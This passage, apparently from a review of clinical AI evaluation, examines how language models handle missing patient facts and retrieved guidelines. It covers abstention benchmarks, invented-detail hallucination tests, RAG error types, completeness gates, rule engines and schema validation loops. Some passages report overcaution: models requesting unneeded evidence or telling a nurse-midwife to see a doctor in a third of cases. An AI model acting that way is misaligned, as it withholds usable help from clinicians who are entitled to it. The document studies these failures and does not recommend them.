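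The prompt may have lowered abstention rates by telling models that exactly one option was correct and asking them to make their "best effort" to choose it. The scoring also rewarded guessing, because it still counted the original answer as correct after the key fact was removed, so a model that sensibly abstained lost accuracy. When GPT-4.1 had no option to abstain, it chose the original answer on 69% of the altered MedQA questions, compared with 82% of the intact ones. The remaining facts may often have pointed to the answer, or the questions may have been in its training data.

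Machcha and colleagues also report that offering the option raised the models' uncertainty more than removing facts did. They measured uncertainty as the number of answers that a model could not rule out at a set confidence level. Adding an option can raise that number simply because there is one more answer to rule out. For GPT-4o-mini on one set of questions, the average rose by exactly one, from 5.71 to 6.71, when the researchers added one option.

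Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to abstention in MedAbstain, and switching on Qwen's "thinking" mode slightly reduced abstention. In ClinDet-Bench, step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a great deal. The reason is hard to identify because the two tests differ in many ways, but ClinDet-Bench's use of scores with stated thresholds may help by giving a model something definite to work through.

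### Later models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of ClinDet-Bench on models from late 2026. Other experiments from the second half of that year cover newer models but use different tasks, so their figures can't be added to the table above.

A newer model can be less cautious than an older one. *When Confidence Fails*, a study from August 2026, let models choose an "insufficient information" option when the question lacked information they needed. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time, and the newer GPT-5 chose it 19% of the time.

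In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested models on conversations instead of multiple-choice questions. He cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and gave the result to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, ask about it or qualify its advice, rather than give a confident, definitive answer as if the message were complete.

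Of the 33 shortened messages Afrasyab audited, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, which makes the gap unusually easy to notice, and 14 were still answerable. He separately examined 28 replies to clinical questions from which relevant information had actually been removed. Four language models acting as judges rated an average of 21% of these replies as overconfident. A majority of three physicians, including Afrasyab, rated 50% as overconfident, so how safe the newer models look depends heavily on who grades them.

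Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, presented 50 synthetic patients to Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra, showing 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the evidence about each patient. The models could diagnose the patient, ask for one more item of evidence or hand the case to a clinician, but were not told how much evidence remained hidden.

In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two models chose different actions on identical evidence. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had seen three quarters of the evidence. Qwen asked for more evidence in 80% of cases at the lowest evidence level and in 50% when it had all the evidence. The requests made with all the evidence look like needless abstention, but some may have been reasonable because a complete file in this dataset can still fit several diagnoses.

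Qwen's questions were not clearly useful either. It gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the item it had asked for, compared with 57% after receiving a randomly chosen item. Yang and Wu consider this difference inconclusive, and they found no reliable improvement in how often the diagnosis was correct.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) also tested the strongest models in these studies on the questions they ask. A model passes a task only if it makes the correct diagnosis, takes all the required clinical actions and asks every question on a list of essential ones. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28.8% of 333 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 24.3%. Because a single omission of any kind fails the task, these rates do not measure imputation, but they show that a capable late-2026 model often leaves something essential undone.

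Current models also seldom decline questions that have an answer. In *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, Claude Opus 5.5 declined 1.5% of the items and got 12.4% wrong. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4%, so it made fewer confident errors than ten models with higher accuracy.

### Adding a detail that does not exist

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. Physicians checked the descriptions. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples of the invented details, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a hallucination when a model elaborated on the invented detail, for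 instance by explaining what it meant.

The six models did this in 66% of cases on average. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination, which HealthDay describes as a one-line caution, lowered the average to 44%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had the lowest rates, 53% without the caution and 23% with it. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely output instead of sampling among alternatives, did not significantly improve the results. This fits the idea that the errors come from the model's estimates of what is likely, not from random variation in its wording.

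These answers can be faithful without being factual, in the terms used for the soft path. The invented test is in the supplied text, so a check that compares the answer with the record would not flag the error.

The experiment uses a strict standard, counting any elaboration on the false detail as a hallucination, whether or not the detail changed the advice. But an invented test is easier to notice than the extraction errors in real records, because a well-informed reader could recognize that no such test exists. When a program attaches a genuine test result to the wrong visit, the prompt contains a value that looks ordinary.

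Every description contained a false detail, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. A model that flagged everything as doubtful would have scored perfectly. The caution may therefore lead models to flag real but unusual findings as well, a hidden drawback like that of the cautious prompt in ClinDet-Bench.

HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that the same group then tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. Some of the prompts were real hospital discharge notes into which the researchers had inserted one false recommendation. Eyal Klang, a senior member of the group, said the wording of a claim affected the models' responses more than whether it was correct. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, according to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, but there were exceptions.

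How much a hallucination matters depends on what it is about. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which were about things that do not exist. They sorted the errors by severity because, for a clinician, acting on a made-up protocol is quite different from trusting a made-up citation. The rates from Omar and colleagues are not broken down by severity.

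### From altered cases to ordinary records

These experiments show cause well because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, but they are much weaker for estimating how often a system will be wrong in a clinic.

A condition left out of a ClinDet-Bench description is unknown, but one left out of a real record, as in the Dutch breast cancer files, is often absent. A model that treats unmentioned conditions as absent will therefore often be right in practice, as it was for most of Vera Zúñiga's case reports. The same assumption fails on almost every undeterminable case in the benchmark, so the benchmark's error rate will overstate how often imputation leads to a wrong conclusion, though not how often it leads to an unsupported one.

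The mix of cases is also artificial, because the researchers chose to make about a third of the ClinDet-Bench cases undeterminable. In real records, that share depends on the score and on the hospital's habits, and it affects the balance between premature judgment and needless abstention. A cautious prompt that helps where many cases are undeterminable could cause needless abstention where most can be determined.

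A short description also gives the model no other records to search. On the soft path, a fact missing from one note may be in another, so the model should search again before abstaining. The ClinDet-Bench prompts also don't include guideline passages or similar past patients. Such material could help a model identify what information it needs, or supply a plausible value to impute.

### Requiring a complete history first

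A designer can stop a model from answering until it has the missing patient information. Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built a completeness gate of this kind in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*. It uses OLDCARTS, a checklist for describing a symptom by its onset, location, duration, character, aggravating or relieving factors, radiation (whether it spreads), timing and severity.

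One language model plays a nurse and interviews the patient. Each question has a tag naming which of eight required items it is about, and ordinary code ticks that item off. If any items are missing when the nurse model tries to hand the case over for diagnosis, the code blocks the handover and returns a list of them.

The researchers tested this on 150 simulated patients, using Llama 3.1 70B. The nurse model covered an average of 6.4 of the eight items with the gate, up from 2.4 without it. The average stayed below eight because the test ended each interview after 15 turns and went on to the diagnosis anyway.

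Fuller histories did not produce better diagnoses. Accuracy was 38.0% without the gate and 32.7% with it, a difference of eight patients that could be due to chance. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the longer conversations did not help a model that made only one attempt at the diagnosis.

Their full system reached 49.3%. It combines the gate with five separate attempts at the diagnosis and a measure of how much those attempts disagree. However, the automated judge marked a case correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the pooled answers from all five attempts, while the other versions had a single attempt. The disagreement measure could not have removed any wrong answers, because the researchers tested the system without the review step that uses it. Much or all of the gain may come from having more guesses. The researchers did not test a version with five attempts and no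 gate, which would have shown whether it does.

The gate also marks an item complete when the nurse model asks about it, even if the patient answers "I don't remember." A stricter gate would mark such an item as unknown and pass that label on to the diagnosis step.

The larger difficulty is that completing a checklist is not the same as having enough information to decide the case. A checklist requires the same items for every patient, including items that cannot change the conclusion. In Vera Zúñiga's test, asking about those items did not improve accuracy. A checklist can also omit the item that decides the case. If the invented patient came in with palpitations, the OLDCARTS gate would require asking when they began and whether the feeling spreads, but not whether the patient has diabetes or has had a stroke.

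## Experiments that vary the retrieved guidance

The experiments in the previous section changed the description of the patient. Retrieved guidance can also mislead a model, even when the patient's record is complete. The guidance may cover the right topic without containing the answer, or it may contain a recommendation meant for a slightly different patient.

### Text that does not contain the answer

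In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from the results of a search. Many evaluations of RAG systems grade only the final answer, so they don't show where an error came from or whether a correct answer depended on the search.

Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, separate the two steps by asking two things about each question. Did any retrieved passage contain the reference answer? And did the model's answer stick to the passages, in the judgment of a second language model? The combinations give four outcomes:

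| | The answer follows the passages | The answer does not follow them |
|---|---|---|
| A passage contains the reference answer | Effective use: 49.2% | Information blindness: 8.5% |
| No passage contains it | Lucky guess: 33.9% | Correct rejection: about 8% |

The rates come from 59 questions about US guidelines on preventive care. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered each question using three retrieved passages. The paper does not report the share of correct rejections, so the table gives the share left after subtracting the other three outcomes from the total.

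The paper defines a lucky guess as a correct answer that the retrieved text does not support, but the sorting never checks whether the answer is correct. It classifies 49 of the 59 answers as either effective use or lucky guesses, but the system got only 42 right, so at least seven of the 49 were wrong. The search found the reference answer for 34 questions, so at least eight of the 42 correct answers had no supporting passage. A few of these may in fact have had one, because the program that looks for the answer in the passages can miss an unusual paraphrase.

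Correct answers of this kind are factual but not faithful to the retrieved passages. They are awkward for a clinician, who will look in the cited passage and not find the claim. In a third of all cases, the second model labeled the answer as based on the passages when they did not contain it, which is a problem for any tool that checks answers against their sources.

Retrieval was still worth having here. Without any passages, Llama got 35% of the questions right, about half as many as with them.

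Retrieved text on the right topic can also lead a model to a wrong answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from a system that answers questions about financial, legal and medical documents. One question was how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered that year but did not mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing. This resembles filling in information that is missing from a patient's record.

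Another question was which stock exchange listed a company. No passage gave the answer, but some mentioned New York, and the model answered the New York Stock Exchange. Asked for the past medical history in a hospital record, the model answered Parkinson's disease, although the patient had been generally healthy and the retrieved text never mentioned the disease.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues had already reported the general effect outside medicine, where a model can give more wrong answers with text that is insufficient to answer the question than with no text at all. Related material may make a model more confident without giving it the fact it needs.

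### Retrieval and stronger models

In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested retrieval in a clinical setting. MAM-AI is an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. It searches 87 guideline documents and adds the three best-matching passages to the prompt of Gemma 4 E4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size).

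On 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, retrieved passages made the model's answers less complete. With the passages, the answers included 27.9% of the key facts in the expert answers, compared with 32.8% without them. About 16% of the model's answers were harmful in both conditions.

The loss was greater for larger models. On HealthBench, where graders score answers against criteria written by physicians, retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter model. Models of roughly that size scored about 0.26 without retrieval, so a drop of 0.10 is more than a third of their score.

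A plausible explanation is that a larger model already has more medical knowledge, so following a weak passage can make its answers worse by a larger margin. Many of the passages were weak, and those retrieved for the Kenyan cases averaged 2.13 on a relevance scale from 0 to 6. The guideline questions in RAG-X, by contrast, could be answered with details that the documents state outright.

One pair of queries shows how retrieving the wrong section on the right topic affects the answer. Both described the same pregnant patient, but one used the words "severe nausea" and the other the medical term, hyperemesis gravidarum. The first query retrieved a section on management, and the answer listed several drugs and a full set of tests. The second retrieved the definition section of the same source and a study exercise for students, and the answer was only that the patient should receive "an antiemetic",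 a drug against nausea. This second answer contains no hallucination but is too vague to be much use to a midwife.

Search programs score how similar each passage is to the query, but Ren found no minimum score that worked for deciding when to ignore the retrieved text. The strictest minimum tested kept only 11% of the passages, yet most of those were not both specific and complete, and it discarded about three quarters of the good ones. In a separate test with another model, Gemma 3n, the similarity score was no better than chance at predicting whether retrieval would improve the answer.

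This matters for the soft path because the system must detect when a search has returned nothing useful. It can't detect this from the search score or from the output of a model that answers anyway.

Ren also supplied passages known to be relevant, so the experiment involved no search. Gemma 4 then contradicted the passages or added an unsupported clinical claim in 2.6% to 3.6% of 2,989 answers, depending on the prompt. These rates come from automated judges that missed some errors. Correcting for these misses gives an estimate of 19% to 54%, but Ren distrusts it because it penalises long answers for correct details that are missing from the three passages.

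With the original prompt, Gemma 4 told the user to see a doctor in a third of the Kenyan cases, which is a poor answer for a nurse-midwife who may be the only clinician available. A new prompt that asked for concrete treatment at the start of the answer reduced this to 3%. In the test with relevant passages, the same prompt raised the number of answers flagged for unsupported additions from 28 to 55. This drawback is minor here, but it has the same cause as the trade-off between premature judgment and needless abstention.

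### Guidance that nearly fits

Misapplied guidance is harder to spot than a vague answer. In Ren's tests, Gemma 3n received a question about a two-week-old baby with jaundice and signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommended ceftriaxone with ampicillin. Ceftriaxone is a common antibiotic for serious infections, but in a jaundiced newborn it can contribute to brain damage. The recommendation is dangerous because of one detail in the question. (Another language model identified this error, and Ren notes that clinicians have yet to review such findings.)

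*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, November 2026) gave models the correct guideline, so a failed search could not explain their errors. The study used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians with a separate article, or monograph, for each condition. Gemini 3 Flash turned these monographs into structured criteria and decision trees, then wrote patient cases that follow them. The main test has 3,200 cases.

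Each model wrote a plan for the patient, and an automated grader compared the plan with the monograph's recommendations. The grader accepted clinically equivalent choices, such as another drug of the same class. Its grade matched the physicians' on 178 of 200 plans.

Without guidance, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced an acceptable plan 83.1% of the time. The rate rose to 88.9% when the model chose up to five monographs by title and read them in full, to 92.4% with the correct monograph, and to 96.2% with only the relevant section of that monograph.

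Retrieval did not harm the stronger models here, although it did in Ren's study. Monographs that the models chose themselves raised the scores of six of the seven models by 5 to 7 points, and that of the weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, by only 1.6. The results probably differ from Ren's because of the text available for retrieval. The researchers had made every case from one of the monographs, so there was always a suitable one to find.

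The remaining errors are the most relevant to the soft path. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all plans by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Main error in the plan | Full correct monograph | Relevant section only |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a first-choice treatment or main test | 1.49% | 1.01% |
| Postponed an urgent step or made it conditional | 1.58% | 1.04% |
| Misapplied subgroup criteria, cutoffs or contraindications | 1.99% | 0.82% |
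| Left out a secondary test or supportive measure | 2.55% | 0.96% |
| Total | 7.61% | 3.83% |

One of the misapplied criteria, for Lyme disease, restricts the confirmatory blood test to one type of antibody, IgG, when joint pain has lasted more than four weeks. The model followed this rule when the prompt contained only the relevant section of the guideline, but ordered tests for both IgG and IgM when it contained the full monograph.

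Another case described a woman whose blood counts were still getting worse 72 hours after a caesarean. Under the guideline, a decline beyond this point rules out uncomplicated HELLP syndrome, a complication of pregnancy, and points to leukaemia. The model diagnosed persistent HELLP or a related clotting disorder and did not consider leukaemia. It gave more weight to the recent birth, the most striking fact in the case, than to the guideline's explicit time limit.

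Misapplication was more than twice as common with the full monograph. A full monograph covers many groups of patients, so it contains many recommendations that nearly fit the patient in the prompt. Retrieving more text can therefore increase misapplication even when all of it is accurate and current.

The true share of misapplied guidance may be higher than 1.99%, because each faulty plan has only one label. One patient had back pain with weakness in the foot, which calls for an immediate MRI scan. The model usually postponed the scan because it applied a rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. In the table, this counts as postponing an urgent step, but the cause was a real rule applied to the wrong patient. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the plans and also assigned the labels, which clinicians did not review, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

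### Guidance from the wrong year or country

Bergamaschi and colleagues also supplied guidance that was wrong for the patient's date or place. In 2025, a US guideline lowered the ten-year cardiovascular risk at which doctors should offer drugs for mildly raised blood pressure from 10% to 7.5%. In one case, a 57-year-old man has a risk of 8.4%, so the old edition recommends only lifestyle changes, while the new one adds medication.

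Without guidance, the seven models followed the current recommendation in an average of 70.9% of the 630 cases of this type. Adding the new edition to the prompt raised this by 15 percentage points. Adding the old edition lowered every model's score below its rate without guidance, so outdated text in the prompt can override a model's otherwise correct answer.

Regional editions had the same effect. US guidance recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for nearly everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. The international edition follows UK guidance here and recommends offering one routinely only if the ten-year risk is at least 10%. The two editions therefore give opposite advice for a 46-year-old woman with a risk of 4.5%.

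Errors from using the wrong edition of the guidance are easier to prevent than errors from misreading a cutoff. A search step can filter documents by date and country before they reach the model, if someone has labelled the documents. The filter would not prevent every error, since the models followed the correct regional edition in only 77.0% of the international cases on average.

### Following a guideline from start to finish

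A recommendation often follows a series of checks, which researchers call a clinical decision pathway. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow such a pathway when given the guideline. They used GPT-5.2 to convert guidelines into decision trees and to write a patient case for each route through a tree. The test set, part of a larger collection called MEGA-CDP, contains 7,458 cases from 440 English and Chinese guidelines.

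When 16 models received the guideline and a complete case, they made the right decision in 57.6% to 75.8% of cases, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores on the BMJ cases. The 16 models were older, and each of their cases had a single correct outcome, whereas the BMJ grader accepts reasonable alternatives.

Reasoning steps that looked sensible did not guarantee the right decision. GPT-5.4's steps matched the reference pathways most closely, but it reached the right outcome in only 63.1% of cases. Qwen3-235B had the highest accuracy, although its steps matched less closely. A clinician who checks only whether the reasoning resembles the guideline could therefore approve a wrong conclusion.

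In a harder version, the models had to ask for the patient's details one at a time, and accuracy fell to between 4.1% and 45.4%. Some of the drop came from models failing to keep to the required format, and the lowest-scoring model completed only 24% of its conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99%, but its accuracy still fell from 75.4% to 45.4%. The soft path is closer to this version when the record is incomplete, because the model must work out which of the guideline's conditions still need an answer.

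### The oncology study and its 42% figure

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the antibiotic pipeline, looked for decisions that no current model gets right in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. They tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer. Of these, 1,586 came from the guidelines of the NCCN, an alliance of US cancer centres, and 419 from published case reports of colorectal cancer. The paper doesn't describe giving the models the guideline text, so they apparently worked from memory.

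All nine models failed to answer 845 items (42.1%) correctly. The rate was 35.7% for the guideline items and 66.4% for the case reports. The case-report rate is a poor measure of adherence to guidelines, because the reference answer is the treatment the patient actually received. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so a model that recommended the standard treatment could easily be marked wrong.

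The models had the most trouble with guideline items that required moving between pathways. For 77% of the items that required sending the patient to another section of the same guideline, such as from drug treatment to the management of brain metastases, no model gave the right answer. The same was true for 65% of the items that required choosing the right pathway at the outset and 22% of those that required choosing between treatments within one pathway. A search step can cause the same difficulty if it retrieves the right guideline but the wrong section.

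The models also did poorly on 348 items where the right response was to request a specific missing fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 24.1% fully correct. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acted too early on about 21% of all guideline items, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models, and this did not give them higher overall scores.

The 42% figure depends on strict scoring. A fixed program, not a language model, marked each answer correct, partial or incorrect, mainly by matching its terms with those of the reference. Zhang and colleagues caution that some of the collective failure may reflect this strictness rather than a limit of the models. They consider the effect small because two oncologists agreed with 93.1% of the verdicts they checked, including all nine "incorrect" ones.

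That reassurance is limited because most of the disputes concern answers marked as partial. On 481 of the 845 items, the program marked all nine models' answers as partial. One of the oncologists disagreed with 9% of the partial verdicts, judging those answers correct. An item drops out of the 845 if even one of its nine answers counts as correct, so a modest number of such changes could noticeably lower the 42%.

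The difficulty with moving between pathways is probably real, but the exact size of the collective failure is uncertain. The answers to these items were mostly far from the reference, with an average content score of 0.09 out of 1, although the same program calculates that score. Two other oncologists reviewed the reference answers for 80 of the 845 items and agreed that two were wrong.

### When a rule exists but a model makes the choice

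A model can have the right facts and rules and still make a wrong choice by applying them incorrectly. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, measured this by giving a model and a rule engine the same inputs. In their system, MedDEx, rules make the choice, as on the hard path, and the model then writes a treatment plan from the result.

The comparison used lung cancer cases and nine guideline scenarios, each for a different group of patients. The task was to assign each patient to the right scenario, given the extracted facts and the correct cancer stage. With only a list of the scenarios, the model chose the reference scenario in 38.3% of cases. Adding the guideline's entry rules word for word raised this to 59.5%, the best result for any prompt. The rule engine reached 79.9%.

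More elaborate prompts still scored below the engine. Step-by-step reasoning gave 58.3%, and nine worked examples lowered the result to 35.4%. The gap was larger in patients whose cancer had spread, where the engine reached 86.8% and the best prompt 52.1%. In the other patients, the figures were 73.5% and 69.4%.

The nine scenarios fall into broader groups, and with step-by-step reasoning the model picked the right group in 94.2% of cases, the same as the engine. Its errors were mostly between neighbouring scenarios, where misapplied guidance is hardest to notice. The engine scored below 100% partly because a program had inferred the reference scenarios from clinicians' treatment plans, and clinicians do not always follow the guideline.

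A second experiment changed how much guidance the model received when it wrote the plan. With only the guideline that the rules had selected, agreement with the reference plans was 65.5 on a scale of 100. With all nine guidelines in the prompt, it fell by 15.7 points to 49.8. Letting the model select one guideline itself lowered agreement by only 4.7 points from 65.5. This small model did better with one guideline that was sometimes the wrong one than with all nine, which is consistent with the advantage of short sections over full monographs in the BMJ tests.

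These results bear on the soft path only indirectly, because a rule existed for every case. They mainly show what a system loses when the model decides a case that the rules could have decided, for instance because the extraction step missed a fact. The models tested were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write the rule code but did not test them on the choice, and such models might follow the entry rules much better.

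The engine's advantage also depended on how many options the rules left open. On MEGA-CDP, where each pathway leads to one conclusion, MedDEx with Qwen3-8B reached 96.3% agreement, compared with 83.7% for the best method that left the decision to the model. On MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions, the rules often left several options for the model to choose among, which is closer to the soft path. The lead there was only 0.3 percentage points (69.7% against 69.4%).

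Comparisons between papers need care. A single call to Qwen3-8B reached the right conclusion in 83.2% of the MEGA-CDP cases in Lu and colleagues' tests, but Chen and colleagues report 60.9% for the same model and cases. The reason is unclear, but the two teams may have presented the guidelines in different forms.

The rules engine's performance also depended on the quality of its inputs. Its agreement with the reference scenarios fell from 67.0% to 24.7% when it received a free-text summary and a cancer stage predicted by the model instead of structured fields and a calculated stage.

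### Returning passages instead of advice

Since models can misapply a guideline they have been given, a designer might stop them from writing advice. The system would search the guidelines and show the clinician the best passages word for word, with their source and date. It could not invent a trial or a dose, because every sentence would come from a published document.

This design also shows the clinician the conditions attached to a recommendation. For the invented patient, the passage would state the required CHADS2 score, and the clinician could notice that the record does not contain enough information to determine the patient's score. A generated answer can omit that condition or state that the patient meets it.

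The clinician would still have to decide whether the passage fits, and people make mistakes here too. Bergamaschi and colleagues asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 of their cases. When the physicians could use their ordinary reference works but no AI, 50.5% of their plans were acceptable. After they read a plan from Gemini 3 Flash and revised their own, 70.0% were acceptable.

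This does not directly compare passages with generated advice. The physicians may not have looked anything up, over half the cases called for hospital or specialist care, and the grading favoured long, complete plans. No group revised its plans without AI, so part of the gain may come from taking a second look. But the result suggests that access to good reference material does not ensure that a busy doctor applies it, and that generated advice can add something.

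Retrieved passages alone help least when none of them fits the case. In Ren's audit, seven search methods together found no complete and specific passage for 10.6% of the Kenyan cases. A single method fails more often. In a separate test, the method used in MAM-AI placed such a passage among its top three results for 70% of the queries.

Finding the right guidance is especially hard before anyone has made a diagnosis. When Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five BMJ monographs by title, it included the right one in 97.3% of the treatment cases but only 56.1% of the diagnostic cases. In diagnostic cases, a passage-only system would often provide accurate text about the wrong disease.

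Ideally the system would show nothing when it has no suitable passage, but the similarity scores in Ren's study were too unreliable to identify these cases. If the system shows the closest passage anyway, a clinician may read it as an endorsement, because it comes from a real guideline and appears in answer to a question about their patient.

How much a designer gives up by using a passage-only system therefore depends on why the hard path returned nothing. If a recommendation exists but nobody has turned it into a rule, the passage may be all the clinician needs. If no recommendation exists, as for most of the patients in the Dutch out-of-hours centres, the system has no passage to show. A model could still suggest what to consider based on its training, but the clinician would have no passage to check the suggestions against.

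## Checking answers against schemas and ontologies

If a designer lets the model write advice, the system can require the answer in a fixed form with a separate field for each item. Ordinary software can then check the answer before a clinician sees it. A data schema formally specifies the form's fields, the type and permitted values of each field, and the relations between fields. Checking an answer against a schema is a kind of post-hoc validation, which means any check applied after the model has produced its answer.

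Suppose the model returns this answer about the invented patient:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | I48.91 |
| Risk score | CHADS2 |
| Age | 70 |
| High blood pressure | present |
| Heart failure | absent |
| Diabetes | absent |
| Earlier stroke | absent |
| Total | 1 |
| Reaches 2? | no |

I48.91 stands for unspecified atrial fibrillation in the US version of ICD-10, the international list of disease codes. The record supports the diagnosis, the age, the high blood pressure and the absence of heart failure. It contains nothing about diabetes or an earlier stroke, so the model filled in both values itself, and its "no" depends on them.

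### Seven checks on one answer

The table below lists seven checks, starting with the easiest to program. The errors are variations on the answer above, and each check misses an error that the next one catches.

| Check | Catches | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | An answer with no total | A total of "about one" |
| Types | "About one", which is not a number | Diabetes: "probably not" |
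| Permitted values | "Probably not", which is not on the list | A total of 9 |
| Ranges | 9, on a scale that ends at 6 | The code I48.7, which looks valid but does not exist |
| Existence of codes | I48.7 | HEART, the chest pain score, used for atrial fibrillation |
| Relations allowed by an ontology | HEART paired with atrial fibrillation | Heart failure: "present" |
| Agreement with the record | Heart failure "present", which the record contradicts | Diabetes "absent", if the check looks only for contradictions |

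The original answer passes the first six checks, and its arithmetic is right. The result of the seventh depends on its design. A search for contradictions finds none, because the record mentions neither condition. A stricter check that requires supporting words from the record for every value, as Vera Zúñiga's system does, flags both imputed fields. This requirement is much easier to apply to separate fields than to free text, where software must first work out what the answer claims.

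An ontology is a formal list of the concepts in a field and the relations that can hold between them. It can record that the CHADS2 score applies to atrial fibrillation, but it contains nothing about individual patients. Checking an answer against an ontology therefore tends to miss misapplied guidance. For example, a link between a score of at least 2 and a treatment is valid even if no one has established the patient's score.

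A code that passes a lookup can still be the wrong one, because the lookup only confirms that the code exists. Choosing the right code takes judgment, and people differ. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) measured agreement between annotators on 20 clinical notes and reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 for the type of item mentioned and 0.72 for its code, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance.

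HL7, the organisation that maintains the FHIR standard for exchanging health records, lists a similar series of checks. It warns that all its automated methods are incomplete because they can test only the rules that software can compute. It says, for example, that they cannot test the rule that the written summary must contain all the clinically important content. When the methods disagree, human inspection decides.

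A badly designed schema can itself cause imputation. If the diabetes field is required and accepts only "present" or "absent", the model has no valid way to report that the patient's diabetes status is missing. Adding "unknown" to the values for that field, and "cannot be determined" to the values for the conclusion, lets the model abstain.

The schema can then link the fields so that code rejects "no" whenever the unknown items could still bring the total to 2. This check would catch an answer that marks diabetes as unknown but still concludes "no", which is roughly what Gemini 3 Pro did in the pancreatitis case. It would not catch the answer above, because the model wrote "absent".

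### SHACL

Many knowledge bases store facts as a graph. Each fact is a triple, such as "patient 1, has diagnosis, atrial fibrillation", and triples connect where they share an item. SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is the standard language for setting conditions on these graphs. W3C, which publishes web standards, adopted it in 2017. A newer version, *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), was still a working draft in August.

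A set of conditions is called a shape. This one covers the diabetes field:

```
ex:AnswerShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Answer ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:diabetes ;
    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:maxCount 1 ;
    sh:in ( "present" "absent" "unknown" )
  ] .
```

The second line applies the shape to everything of type "Answer". The rest requires exactly one value for diabetes, from the three in brackets. If an answer has no value for diabetes, the software returns a report identifying the answer, the field and the broken condition, in this case the minimum count. The value "absent" satisfies the shape whether or not the record supports it.

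### Sending errors back to the model

Because a validation report identifies the faulty field, software can return the report to the model, request a correction and check the new answer. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) tested this kind of repair loop on three small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test used 320 clinical scenarios across ten specialties, drawn from guidelines and textbooks, not from patients.

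Each prompt contained the schema and two sample answers. A validator then checked required fields, types, permitted values, formats and ranges, and the model had up to three attempts to repair an answer that failed. Compliance with the schema rose from 89.0% of answers (854 of 960) to 99.0% (950 of 960). All successful repairs took one or two attempts, so the loop averaged only 1.1 to 1.2 model calls per scenario.

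Of the 106 answers that failed at first, Shen classifies 102 (96%) as format failures. For instance, a model wrote BD for "twice daily" where the schema required the US abbreviation BID, or CPT_74140 where it required only the procedure code, 74140. A short program could convert many of these without calling the model again and risking other changes to the answer.

The 96% partly reflects what the validator can detect. It cannot detect a wrong diagnosis, and it accepts a nonexistent code if the format is right. Shen also reports that no answer went from compliant to non-compliant, but the design guarantees this because the loop never sends back a compliant answer.

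Shen did not assess clinical correctness before or after the repairs, so the study cannot show whether a repair altered a drug or a dose. One remaining failure suggests how a repair might change a dose. The model had given a dose in mg/kg/hour, a normal unit for a continuous infusion, but the schema allowed only mg, ml, g, mcg and "units". If the model had changed the unit to mg, the answer would have passed the schema check with the wrong dose.

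A stricter validator does not remove this problem. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* describes a repair loop that uses HL7's official validator. *Infherno* (2025), which describes a system that turns clinical notes into FHIR records, reports that its validation loop keeps the records in the correct format, but that judging whether two records have the same meaning is still difficult.

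### A field that accepts only "true"

Shen's schema includes two safety flags, one for allergy checking and one for drug interaction screening. Both accept only the value "true". The models worked from the scenario, the schema and the sample answers, and the paper mentions no drug database they could consult.

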